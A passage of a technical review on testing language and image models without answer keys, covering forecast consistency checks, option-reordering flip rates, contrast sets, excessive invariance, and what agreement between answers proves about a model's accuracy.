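For forecasts of 50% and 60%, the best p is 45% and V is about 0.010, the level at which the researchers count a check as failed. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but their V is 0.057. The higher value makes sense because a probability of 1% is very different from the 11% that the other forecast implies. A similar calculation for deadlines gives 0.011 if a forecaster puts the chance of a Mars landing at 40% by 2030 and 30% by 2035.

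The researchers tested forecasters based on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, using questions whose outcomes became known after the models were trained but before the study. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

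| Check | What it requires | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | same probability for both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: error rate on college-level MMLU | | 0.55 | 0.38 |

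The combined measure was only slightly better than an ordinary knowledge test at identifying the accurate forecasters. A second measure, which scales each violation by the random noise expected in a forecast, reached correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The news questions had only 12 forecasters, some of them the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning, so a correlation of 0.49 could easily be due to chance. The conditional check did well on both sets of questions, which makes it the most promising.

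One possible reason is that the conditional check is hard to pass without real forecasts. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and consequence checks, but it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Failures were common even for o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time. On the questions from forecasting sites, it failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks, which involve no negation. Most of its negation failures may therefore reflect forecasts that vary from one request to the next rather than a particular difficulty with the word "not".

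Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by replacing them with the consistent prices the trader would choose. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but it didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. Consistency and accuracy can be correlated across models even if making one model more consistent doesn't make it more accurate.

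### Swapped function names

In Python, `print` displays something and `len` measures its length. The statement `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names. The code to display the length of x is then `len(print(x))` instead of `print(len(x))`. T adds the statement, and T′ swaps the names in the correct code.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 such tests from real functions. Every model whose probabilities they could compute gave the wrong version a higher probability in every test, and in some model families the larger models preferred it more strongly. When chat models had to choose between the two versions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time and two Claude models 10 to 18% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models wrote or chose the usual code as if the first line weren't there.

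Strong reasoning models have mostly overcome this problem. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) reports that GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano still scored below 3% when they answered directly. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test.

### Models that are too invariant

An image classifier can ignore almost everything people see in a picture. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that turns an image into a list of numbers, uses some of them to choose the class and ignores the rest. It can also run backwards, turning the numbers into an image. They combined the class numbers from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the classifier backwards. The result looked like the second image,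 but the classifier gave it the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. An ordinary classifier had the same weakness.

Training a model to resist small changes can make it more likely to ignore changes that should alter its answer, as Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used handwritten digits to show that this happens because a small change can turn one digit into another. One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the original label for 87% of the test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes within that limit can alter which digit a person sees. The model agreed with human readers on 60% of the images that a program had altered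 in this way, and on only 12%, which is about chance, of those that the researchers had altered by hand.

The guarantee was mathematically sound, but it covered changes that were relevant to the answer. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that there is no easy way to choose a better limit. If someone had a measure of distance that always put two images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, they could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one. So finding such a measure is as hard as solving the original task.

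Language models can also be too invariant. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) changed a decisive word in programming problems, for example from "max" to "min", and gave the changed problems to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correct program for the changed problem should fail the original problem's tests, but 46% of the models' programs still passed them. In those cases, the models had apparently solved the familiar original problem instead of the changed one.

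The 54% may overstate how often the models noticed the change, because it includes programs that failed because of unrelated bugs. But the prompts still contained the original function names, which may have contradicted the new wording. When the researchers replaced these with a neutral name, the share of programs that passed the old tests fell to 34%. Versions of the models that reasoned first did no better at adapting.

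### Contrast sets

A *contrast set* is a group of very similar questions, usually with different correct answers. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts write contrast sets for ten language benchmarks. In one example, the original sentence says that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once" she was picked as an astronaut. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. They measured accuracy on the edited questions and *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right.

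| Benchmark | Task | Original questions | Edited questions | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a text | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2 | statements about two pictures | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

Contrast consistency scores look alarming partly because the model must get several answers right at once. IMDb has one edited review for each original. If a model's errors on the two were independent, it would get both right 79% of the time (0.938 × 0.842), close to the measured 77.8%. NLVR2 has about two edited versions per original, which lowers its score further. The drop in accuracy on edited questions is clearer evidence of a weakness in the model. On IMDb, the model's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. People did almost equally well on both (94.3%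 and 93.9%), so the edits hadn't simply made the task harder.

These models are long out of date, and a current language model can do much better on this kind of test. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether a model can tell misogynistic abuse from text that only quotes or condemns it. It uses 416 short texts in a mixture of Hindi and English, in pairs that differ slightly. Given instructions that explained the distinction, one large language model matched all 416 labels.

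Contrast sets give up much of the advantage of testing without an answer key, because someone has to write each edit and work out the new correct answer. This took Gardner and colleagues one to three minutes per question for most benchmarks and about 15 minutes per question for a grammar benchmark. A tester can save some of this work by checking only that the answer changes, but a model can then pass by switching from one wrong answer to another.

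## What a failed check proves and what a passed one does not

Unlike a contrast set, a reordering test needs no correct answers, yet it can prove that a model made a mistake. If a question has one correct option and the change is valid, two different answers can't both be right, but two identical answers could both be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same asymmetry for two experts who take a test. They can't both have full marks if they disagree, but if they agree on everything, their score could be anything from zero to full marks.

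### The least error that a failure proves

Suppose a model answers ten four-option questions, each in all four cyclic orders of its options, for a total of 40 answers. The second column shows how often the model chose each answer, counted by its content.

| Question | Times it chose each content | Share of the most frequent answer | Pairs that differ, out of 6 | Fewest wrong answers possible | Most wrong answers possible |
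|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (each) | 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 and 7 (each) | 3, 1 | 75% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 2, 2 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 2, 1, 1 | 50% | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Let A be the average accuracy over m orders, so that 1 − A is the average error. A tester can put a lower limit on the error from any of these measures:

- **Flip rate F.** Each question that flips includes a wrong answer, so the bound on how often accurate models can flip also gives 1 − A ≥ F/m. Here F is 50% and m is 4, so the error is at least 12.5%, or 5 of the 40 answers.
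- **Pairwise flip rate P.** Two answers that differ include at least one wrong answer. The average number of wrong answers in a pair is 2(1 − A), so 1 − A ≥ P/2. Here 21 of the 60 pairs differ, so P is 35% and the error is at least 17.5%.
- **Mean share of the most frequent answer, S.** The model can't have chosen the correct option more often than the option it chose most. Its accuracy on each question is therefore at most the share of the most frequent answer, and averaging over questions gives A ≤ S. Here S is 77.5%, so the error is at least 22.5%, or 9 of the 40 answers.

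The limit from S is at least as strong as the one from P, which is at least as strong as the one from F. A question that flips has at least m − 1 differing pairs out of m(m − 1)/2, which is a share of at least 2/m, and half of that is 1/m. So P/2 can't be smaller than F/m. P/2 is also a lower limit on the error under every possible answer key, including the one where the most frequent answer to each question is right. The error under that key is exactly 1 − S, so P/2 can't be larger than 1 − S.

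These 40 answers can't support a stronger limit than 22.5%, because the same key fits everything the tester has seen. A key that gives the model a much lower score fits too. If the model never chose the correct option on questions 1 to 9, it gave 39 wrong answers and its accuracy was 2.5%. Its one right answer would be on question 10, where it chose all four options and so must have been right once.

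A changed answer proves an error even if random sampling caused the change. A tester needs the repeat control only to show that option order was the cause. The proof is weaker when some of the changes made to the questions may be invalid. If that could be true for a share v of the questions, the flip rate F proves only that the error rate is at least (F − v)/m.

Adding orders can also weaken the limit from the flip rate. Ok and colleagues found a mean flip rate of 37.7% over the cyclic orders, which implies an average error of at least 9.4%. The 47.2% they found over all 24 orders implies an average error of only at least 2.0%, because a question then counts as flipping even if just one of its 24 answers differs. The limits from P and S don't have this problem, and neither does the limit on worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy is at most 1 − F however many orders the tester uses, because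 answers that differ between orders can't all be right.

None of this sets a minimum error rate for the published order alone. In the example, the model could have answered all ten questions correctly in that order and made all its mistakes in the other three orders.

A similar argument works for numbers. If two ratings a and b should both equal an unknown true value y, then

|a − y| + |b − y| ≥ |a − b|,

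so at least one rating is wrong by half the difference or more. Fluri and colleagues found that turning or mirroring a chess position changed Leela's estimate of the winning chance by up to 69 percentage points. At least one of those two estimates was therefore off by 34.5 points or more.

These limits can serve as an alarm. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes "no-knowledge alarms" for AI systems that grade other systems. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off when no possible answer key would let the graders meet it. For the model in the example, a requirement of 80% average accuracy would set off the alarm, because S is 77.5%. A requirement of 75% would not, even though the model's accuracy could be 2.5%.

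### How much error the limits miss

For the four small models that Hanna and Feng tested on MMLU, the table compares the error that the flip rate proves with the error they measured using labels. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the proven error is an average over the cyclic orders and the measured error is for the published order.

| Model | Flip rate | Error proved by flips | Measured error |
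|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3% | 5.1% | 18.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 7.8% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 13.7% | 40.9% |

The flip rate proves roughly a third of each model's error. A tester can't use that fraction as a constant to correct the estimate, because it depends on how often a model repeats its mistakes and is zero for a model that repeats all of them.

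The limits also don't show which answers are wrong. On question 6, the model chose one option three times and another once. The single answer may be the right one, as with Phi-3-mini and the radiator, where only one of the four answers was correct. Choosing the majority answer is a reasonable guess, but it requires an assumption about how the model makes mistakes that the proof doesn't need.

### Stable answers that are wrong

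A flip rate of zero puts no upper limit on the error rate. A rule that always picks the option whose text comes first in the alphabet never flips on any question with four different options. Given heat, light, solar and electrical, it picks electrical in all 24 orders. If the correct option is equally likely to have any place in the alphabetical order, the rule is right 25% of the time, the same as guessing. Someone with the answer key could write a rule that never flips and is always wrong, by picking the next option in the alphabet after the correct one.

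*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured the accuracy of simple rules on 11,990 questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. Picking the option with the most words was right 30.1% of the time, and picking the longest option was right 27.8% of the time. Neither rule can flip when the options are reordered, provided that ties are settled without using the order. Always answering A was right 28.9% of the time in the published order, but it would flip on every question. So rules that use no legal knowledge can have almost the same accuracy but flip rates of 0% and 100%.

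In a more realistic case, Hanna and Feng had a model answer each question in its own words without seeing the options. A program then matched this answer to an option, looking first for identical text, then for one text contained in the other, and finally for the option closest in meaning according to a standard text-similarity model. No step depended on the order of the options, so the flip rate was zero by construction. The table compares this procedure's accuracy with that of asking for a letter directly.

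| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, matched | ARC-Challenge, direct | ARC-Challenge, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 46.7% | 95.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 44.7% | 94.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 40.7% | 89.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 37.4% | 77.2% | 42.8% |

These figures count a question as wrong if the procedure produced no usable choice, which happened on 14 to 20% of the MMLU questions. Accuracy on the remaining questions was still only 45 to 56%. A tester without labels who compared the two procedures by flip rate would have chosen the matching program, which would have lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU by 35 points.

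A lower flip rate doesn't always come with lower accuracy. When a language model did the matching instead of the program, GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU was 12.6%, compared with 20.3% for direct answers, and its accuracy was about the same (81.6% compared with 81.8%). Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason before choosing a letter raised accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered the flip rate by 7.2 points. Since a lower flip rate can come with higher, equal or much lower accuracy, it can't show on its own that a procedure has improved. For the same reason, training a model only to give consistent answers won't necessarily make it more truthful.

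Simple decision rules can produce the same illusion outside multiple choice. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. The model denied bail at first but granted it for a worse record in only 5% of cases. Its bail decisions were far more consistent than its forecasts of future events. The researchers attribute this to each suspect being described by only a few features, so that the model could apply a simple rule. They note that the decisions may still be legally wrong.

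### Mistakes that never vary

Asking the identical question again, like reordering the options, misses mistakes that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers per question from Qwen and Llama models of nine sizes. They separated mistakes that varied between the answers from mistakes that had the same meaning every time. On science questions, larger models made far fewer of the varying mistakes than smaller ones did, but about as many or slightly more of the constant ones.

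The researchers also tested a method that flags an answer as doubtful when repeated answers disagree. It distinguished varying mistakes from correct answers well (AUC 0.82 to 0.92), but did no better than guessing on constant mistakes (AUC 0.36 to 0.54). This failure was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had selected mistakes on which the answers agreed. The trend with model size is more worrying. If it also holds for reordering and for today's models, which the study didn't test, then better models will have a larger share of their remaining mistakes pass the check.

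Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer to some questions however the options were ordered. Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave that same wrong answer on only 9.6% of those questions. Comparing different models can therefore expose some errors that reordering cannot.

### Right for a reason unrelated to the question

An answer can be stable and correct even if the model hasn't seen the question. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options from the judges' examination, in eight random orders. It picked the correct option every time on 1,419 questions, or 11.8% of the set. Random guessing would have done this on fewer than one.

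One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", which is the civil code's wording. One of the wrong options is to carry out "various everyday transactions", which isn't legal language. Someone who knows the code could choose between them without reading the question, and Ovcharov suspects the models do something similar. He removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone, but GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the rest correctly without seeing the question.

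The problem extends beyond law. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a classifier trained on the options alone reached 41% accuracy on a ten-option benchmark, where guessing gives 10%. Clues in an option's wording move with it, so reordering the options can't reveal that a model relies on those clues. Hiding the question can reveal this, as can editing the question so that a different option becomes correct.

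### What a pass does rule out

A passed check rules out only the errors that the change would have exposed. *Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2025) illustrates this with a faulty program that computes the distance between two numbers. If x is greater than y, the program correctly returns x − y. Otherwise it returns y − x + 1, which is too large by 1. The correct result in each run below is 1.

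| Change | First run | Second run | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two numbers | (2, 3) gives 2 | (3, 2) gives 1 | fails |
| Add 3 to both numbers | (2, 3) gives 2 | (5, 6) gives 2 | passes |

Both changes are valid, but only the swap makes the program run different code. If we add 3 to both numbers, the program makes exactly the same mistake. Ba and colleagues argue that a check can typically expose a bug only if the bug affects one run and not the other. They examined 64 real bugs that such checks had found in database engines, compilers and programs that solve logical constraints. For 50 of them, the fix involved code that only one of the two runs had executed.

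Reordering the options can expose a preference for the letter A, because that preference favours a different option in each order. A model that falsely believes radiators give off light favours the same wrong option in every order, so reordering doesn't reveal the mistake. If a model chooses the same option in all four cyclic orders, the letters didn't decide its answer in those orders. It may still have a letter preference too weak to override its preference for the option's content.

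A low flip rate also limits how much a benchmark score can change when the options are reordered. The model gets a stable question either right in every tested order or wrong in every one, so only questions that flip can change the score. As Ok and colleagues point out, the accuracies in any two of the cyclic orders therefore differ by at most the flip rate. If the flip rate is 2% and the score is 70% in one order, the score in any other cyclic order must be between 68% and 72%. Without an answer key, though, the tester still doesn't know whether the score is high.

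Even this holds only for the orders tested. One in ten stable questions flipped in another balanced set of four orders, and the mean flip rates of Ok and colleagues imply that about 15% of the questions that were stable in the cyclic orders flipped in at least one of the 24. For six of the models, the cyclic orders revealed only 76.9% of the questions that a model got right in some of the 24 orders and wrong in others.

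Passing a check for one kind of change is even weaker evidence about other kinds. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. The share of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% in the negation check, but it rose from 12.5% to 17.3% in the paraphrase check and from 58.8% to 68.6% in a check based on Bayes' rule, which relates two conditional probabilities. The researchers considered the paraphrase increase slight and the Bayes' rule increase insignificant, but neither result suggests that the improvement carried over.

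### Does a failure show that the model doesn't know?

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models and warns that a single test, passed or failed, doesn't prove whether a model has an ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something else about the task may have caused it.

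When Phi-3-mini gave its three wrong answers about the radiator, for example, it still assigned heat probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and almost all the rest went to whichever option was listed first. The model's probabilities distinguished heat from the other options, but its bias toward A made it choose the first option instead.

In Hanna and Feng's experiment, the loss of accuracy happened after the model had answered, when a program matched its answer to an option. The program reached 83.4% accuracy on MMLU when GPT-4.1 mini could see the options while writing its answer, and 46.7% when it couldn't. The researchers think that answers written without the options often used different words, which the program couldn't match. That explanation fits the good results when a language model did the matching, though the language model may also have used its own knowledge to choose an option.

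An invariance check tests the whole answering procedure: the prompt, the list of options, the model and the software that extracts the answer. This is the right thing to test for a company that uses the procedure to route customers' requests, because a wrong choice does the same damage whichever part caused it. Someone who wants to find out what the model has learned also has to try other ways of asking.

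Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. They showed models pairs of sentences, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", and asked which was better English. They also measured directly which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because it didn't require the model to interpret a question about grammar and reply with a number.

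A failed check may not show which ability a model lacks, because the change itself can add a difficulty. Models did worse on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" when the puzzles used an alphabet in a scrambled order. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool.

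Looking inside the model gives another kind of evidence. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict the correct option from a model's internal vectors. If the probe is more accurate than the model's own answers, the model may contain knowledge that it doesn't use. The table shows the accuracy of two models and how many points higher the probe scored.

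| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic with four options | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

The gain on TruthfulQA may overstate how much knowledge the models contain. The probe was trained on labelled questions from the same benchmark, so it could pick up patterns in the correct answers as well as the models' knowledge. On a benchmark about social bias, for instance, the correct answer to about half the questions is that there isn't enough information. Llama chose that option in only 13 to 27% of cases, and the probe in 38 to 51%. A classifier could improve its score there just by learning how common that answer is.

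On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where researchers have measured many of the order effects, the probe found almost no knowledge that the models weren't already using. This is evidence that the models didn't have much unused knowledge when they answered wrongly on those benchmarks. It isn't conclusive, because the probe read the vectors after the model had processed the options in one particular order, and that order may have affected what the vectors contained.

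## Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement between a model's answers sets only an upper limit on its accuracy. To estimate accuracy from agreement, the tester has to assume something about how the model makes mistakes, and different assumptions give very different estimates.

### One agreement rate, many accuracies

The simplest assumption is the one behind the independence baseline for flip rates, that a model makes independent, evenly spread mistakes on equally hard questions. With four options and accuracy a, its consistency rate (the share of pairs of answers that agree) is then

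c = a² + (1 − a)²/3.

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(12c − 3))/4.

If 72% of pairs agree, the square root is about 2.37 and the estimated accuracy is 84%. When accuracy is close to guessing, the formula is ambiguous because the equation has a second solution, with a minus sign in front of the root. At c = 0.28, the accuracy could be 40% or 10%. Below c = 0.25 there is no solution. A model that always answers A has a consistency rate of zero over the cyclic orders, so the lack of a solution at least shows that the assumption is wrong.

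No such warning appears when a model repeats its mistakes. Suppose it gets 80% of the questions right in every order and, for each of the other 20%, gives the same wrong answer in every order. Then c = 1 and the estimate is 100%.

We could assume instead that the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the remaining share g at random. Its accuracy is k + g/4. Its consistency rate is also k + g/4, so a = c. If a further share w of the questions is stable-wrong, those questions add to the consistency but not to the accuracy, and

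a = c − w.

| Assumption | Accuracy if 72% of pairs agree |
|---|---|
| Independent mistakes on equally hard questions | 84% |
| The model either knows the answer or guesses | 72% |
| The same, but 10% of questions are stable-wrong | 62% |
| No assumption | at most 86% |

Without labels, the tester can't find w, because a stable wrong answer looks exactly like a known one.

The next table compares two of these estimates with measured accuracy. The Qwen3 figures come from Khan and colleagues' study of rounded weights. Nalbandyan and colleagues tested the two Llama models on MMLU-Pro with ten option orders per question. For ten options, the first formula becomes (1 + 3√(10c − 1))/10.

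| Model | Consistency rate | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if the model knows or guesses | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 75% | 58% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72% | 84% | 72% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 76.6% | 87% | 77% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 76.1% | 87% | 76% | 57.5% |

Both estimates are too high for all four models, and the one that assumes independence is much further off. The two Llama models are the same size and almost equally consistent, but their accuracies differ by 9.6 points before rounding, so no formula that uses only the consistency rate could be accurate for both.

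Repeating the identical question can be even more misleading. When Nalbandyan and colleagues asked each MMLU-Pro question five times with random sampling, the smallest of their nine models, Qwen-2 7B, was the most consistent. Its answers agreed in 92.5% of pairs, which would give an estimated accuracy of 96% under the independence formula, but its actual accuracy was 44.6%.

### Three classifiers with independent mistakes

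Independence is more plausible for answers from different systems. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, showed that three classifiers are then enough to find every error rate exactly. They considered yes-or-no questions, on which two classifiers agree if both are right or both are wrong. With error rates e₁ and e₂ and independent mistakes, the agreement rate c₁₂ satisfies

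2c₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Three classifiers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Solving for the first error rate gives

1 − 2e₁ = √((2c₁₂ − 1)(2c₁₃ − 1)/(2c₂₃ − 1)).

If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, the right-hand side is √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, so e₁ is 10%. The other two error rates are 20% and 30%.

The method must also assume that the classifiers do better than chance. If all three reversed every answer, they would agree just as often, but their error rates would be 90%, 80% and 70%. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses a similar product structure to handle many classifiers at once.

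Platanios and colleagues used several test cases, one of which was a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as cities and foods. One of its classifiers uses spelling, since a name that ends in "burgh" may be a city, and another uses the surrounding words, such as "mayor of". These classifiers go wrong for different reasons, whereas a single language model given the same options in three orders goes wrong for mostly the same reasons each time.

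When classifiers' mistakes are related, their agreement rates don't provide enough equations to determine their error rates. N classifiers give 2ᴺ − N − 1 equations, but there are 2ᴺ − 1 unknowns, counting each classifier's error rate and how often each group of classifiers errs together. Platanios and colleagues therefore pick the solution in which the mistakes are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow. Their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies on two real datasets. However, if three classifiers made identical mistakes on 20% of the questions, they would always agree, and the method would estimate their error rate as zero.

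*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) argues that if the square root in the solution is irrational, the mistakes on that test can't have been exactly independent, because every error rate on a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers. With real data, the square root will be irrational nearly every time, since even unrelated mistakes rarely overlap by exactly the expected number. An irrational root therefore shows that the independence assumption isn't exact, but it doesn't show how far off the estimate is.

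Logical rules can expose some of the mistakes that classifiers share. If all of them label a phrase as both a city and a food, a rule that nothing can be both reveals the error even though the classifiers agree. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added such rules in a successor paper, also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, and again estimated accuracy to within a few percent, this time on four datasets.

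### When disagreement equals error

For some image classifiers, the rate at which two separately trained copies disagree is close to their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same images, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data, and counted how often each pair disagreed on new, unlabelled images. If each network has an error rate of e, the disagreement rate could be anything from zero to 2e. In these experiments, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, even for networks that were wrong more than half the time.

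They proved that the two are equal on average if the networks are jointly calibrated. Suppose that, on each of ten pictures, 70% of such networks answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog". Two networks chosen at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The error depends on what the pictures show:

| Correct answers | Error of a random network | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cats, 3 dogs | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% | 42% |
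| 10 cats | 30% | 42% |
| 10 dogs | 70% | 42% |

The networks are calibrated only in the first row, where the answer that 70% of them give is right 70% of the time. In that case, the second network of a pair can serve as the answer key, because its answers have the same distribution as the correct ones.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that this argument is circular. The tester needs labels for the new images to know that the networks are calibrated on them, and could use those same labels to measure the error directly. The tester also can't rely on calibration carrying over from other data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on one image dataset and tested them on that dataset's test images and on images from another source. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose on both, and it was worse overall on the images from the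 other source.

Jiang and colleagues accepted the point and added a caveat to the final version of their paper. They had also found exceptions themselves. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, the rule held approximately for most changes of style, but not for changes from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs. The objection doesn't undermine the original observation, since Kirsch and Gal also saw error rise almost linearly with disagreement. They concluded that calibration doesn't explain why.

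The same theorem applies to option orders if we replace the random network with a random order. It requires that an option the model chooses in 70% of orders be right 70% of the time, and that an option it chooses in every order always be right. A model that either knows or guesses meets this condition, which is why its accuracy equals its consistency rate. A model with stable-wrong answers does not, and the gap between its accuracy and its consistency rate varies. In the tests of decision models by Liu and colleagues, Jev's error was 3.9 times its pairwise flip rate on MMLU (8.2% against 2.1%) but only 1.9 times on MMLU-Pro (18.7% against 9.6%). A tester who used the ratio from one benchmark to estimate error on the other would therefore be off by a factor of about two.

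### Effective invariance for image models

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, combined agreement with confidence. Their measure, *effective invariance*, compares a model's answers to an image and to a changed version of it. If p and p′ are the probabilities that the model gives to its leading class for each, then

EI = √(p × p′) if the two leading classes are the same, and 0 otherwise.

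A model that is 90% sure an upright picture shows a cat, and 40% sure when the picture is rotated 180 degrees, scores 0.6 on that picture. If it answers "dog" for the rotated picture, it scores zero, however confident it is. The model's overall score is the average over all test images.

The researchers tested 150 models that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They rotated the images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which moves the pixels without blending them. In a separate test, they removed the colour. They then stretched the accuracy scale near 0 and 100% and compared the scores with accuracy on ordinary photographs and on harder sets, such as sketches and artworks.

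| What the researchers compared | Correlation between invariance and accuracy |
|---|---|
| 150 models, rotation | above 0.915 |
| 150 models, no colour | above 0.840 |
| One model on many sets of damaged images, for each of three models | above 0.93 |

Confidence matters most on hard images. A more common measure is the distance between the two full sets of probabilities, but a model that can't recognize an image spreads its probabilities thinly both times, so the distance is small and the model looks invariant. This distance should correlate negatively with accuracy. The correlation was −0.86 on ordinary photographs, but between −0.30 and 0.13 on three harder sets. Effective invariance had a correlation with accuracy above 0.9 on all four sets. Confidence alone also did poorly on the harder sets, and agreement alone did somewhat worse than the two combined.

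To use these correlations to estimate accuracy from a score, the tester has to fit a line to models or test sets with known accuracy and hope that the new case lies on it. Deng and colleagues warn that networks with built-in rotation invariance may not fit the line. Such a network would always choose the same class after a rotation, whether or not the class was right. Calibration can also lower a model's effective invariance without changing any of its answers.

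Part of the correlation between invariance and accuracy probably comes from the amount of training data, since models trained on far more images tended to score higher on both. Either score can still be used to predict the other.

### Flip rates and accuracy across language models

The best evidence for language models is the strong link between flip rate and accuracy that Ok and colleagues found across 41 open models. Both measures come from the same answers, which could inflate the correlation, so the researchers also took them from separate material:

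| Source of the flip rate | Source of the accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | The same questions | −0.95 |
| Four fifths of the questions | The remaining fifth | −0.94 |
| One benchmark | Five other benchmarks | −0.89 |
| Cyclic orders | The other orders | −0.98 |

The third row is the most relevant to ranking models because its −0.89 is an average of correlations that each compare models on the same benchmark. The other correlations mix models and benchmarks, so they partly reflect that any model flips less on easy questions.

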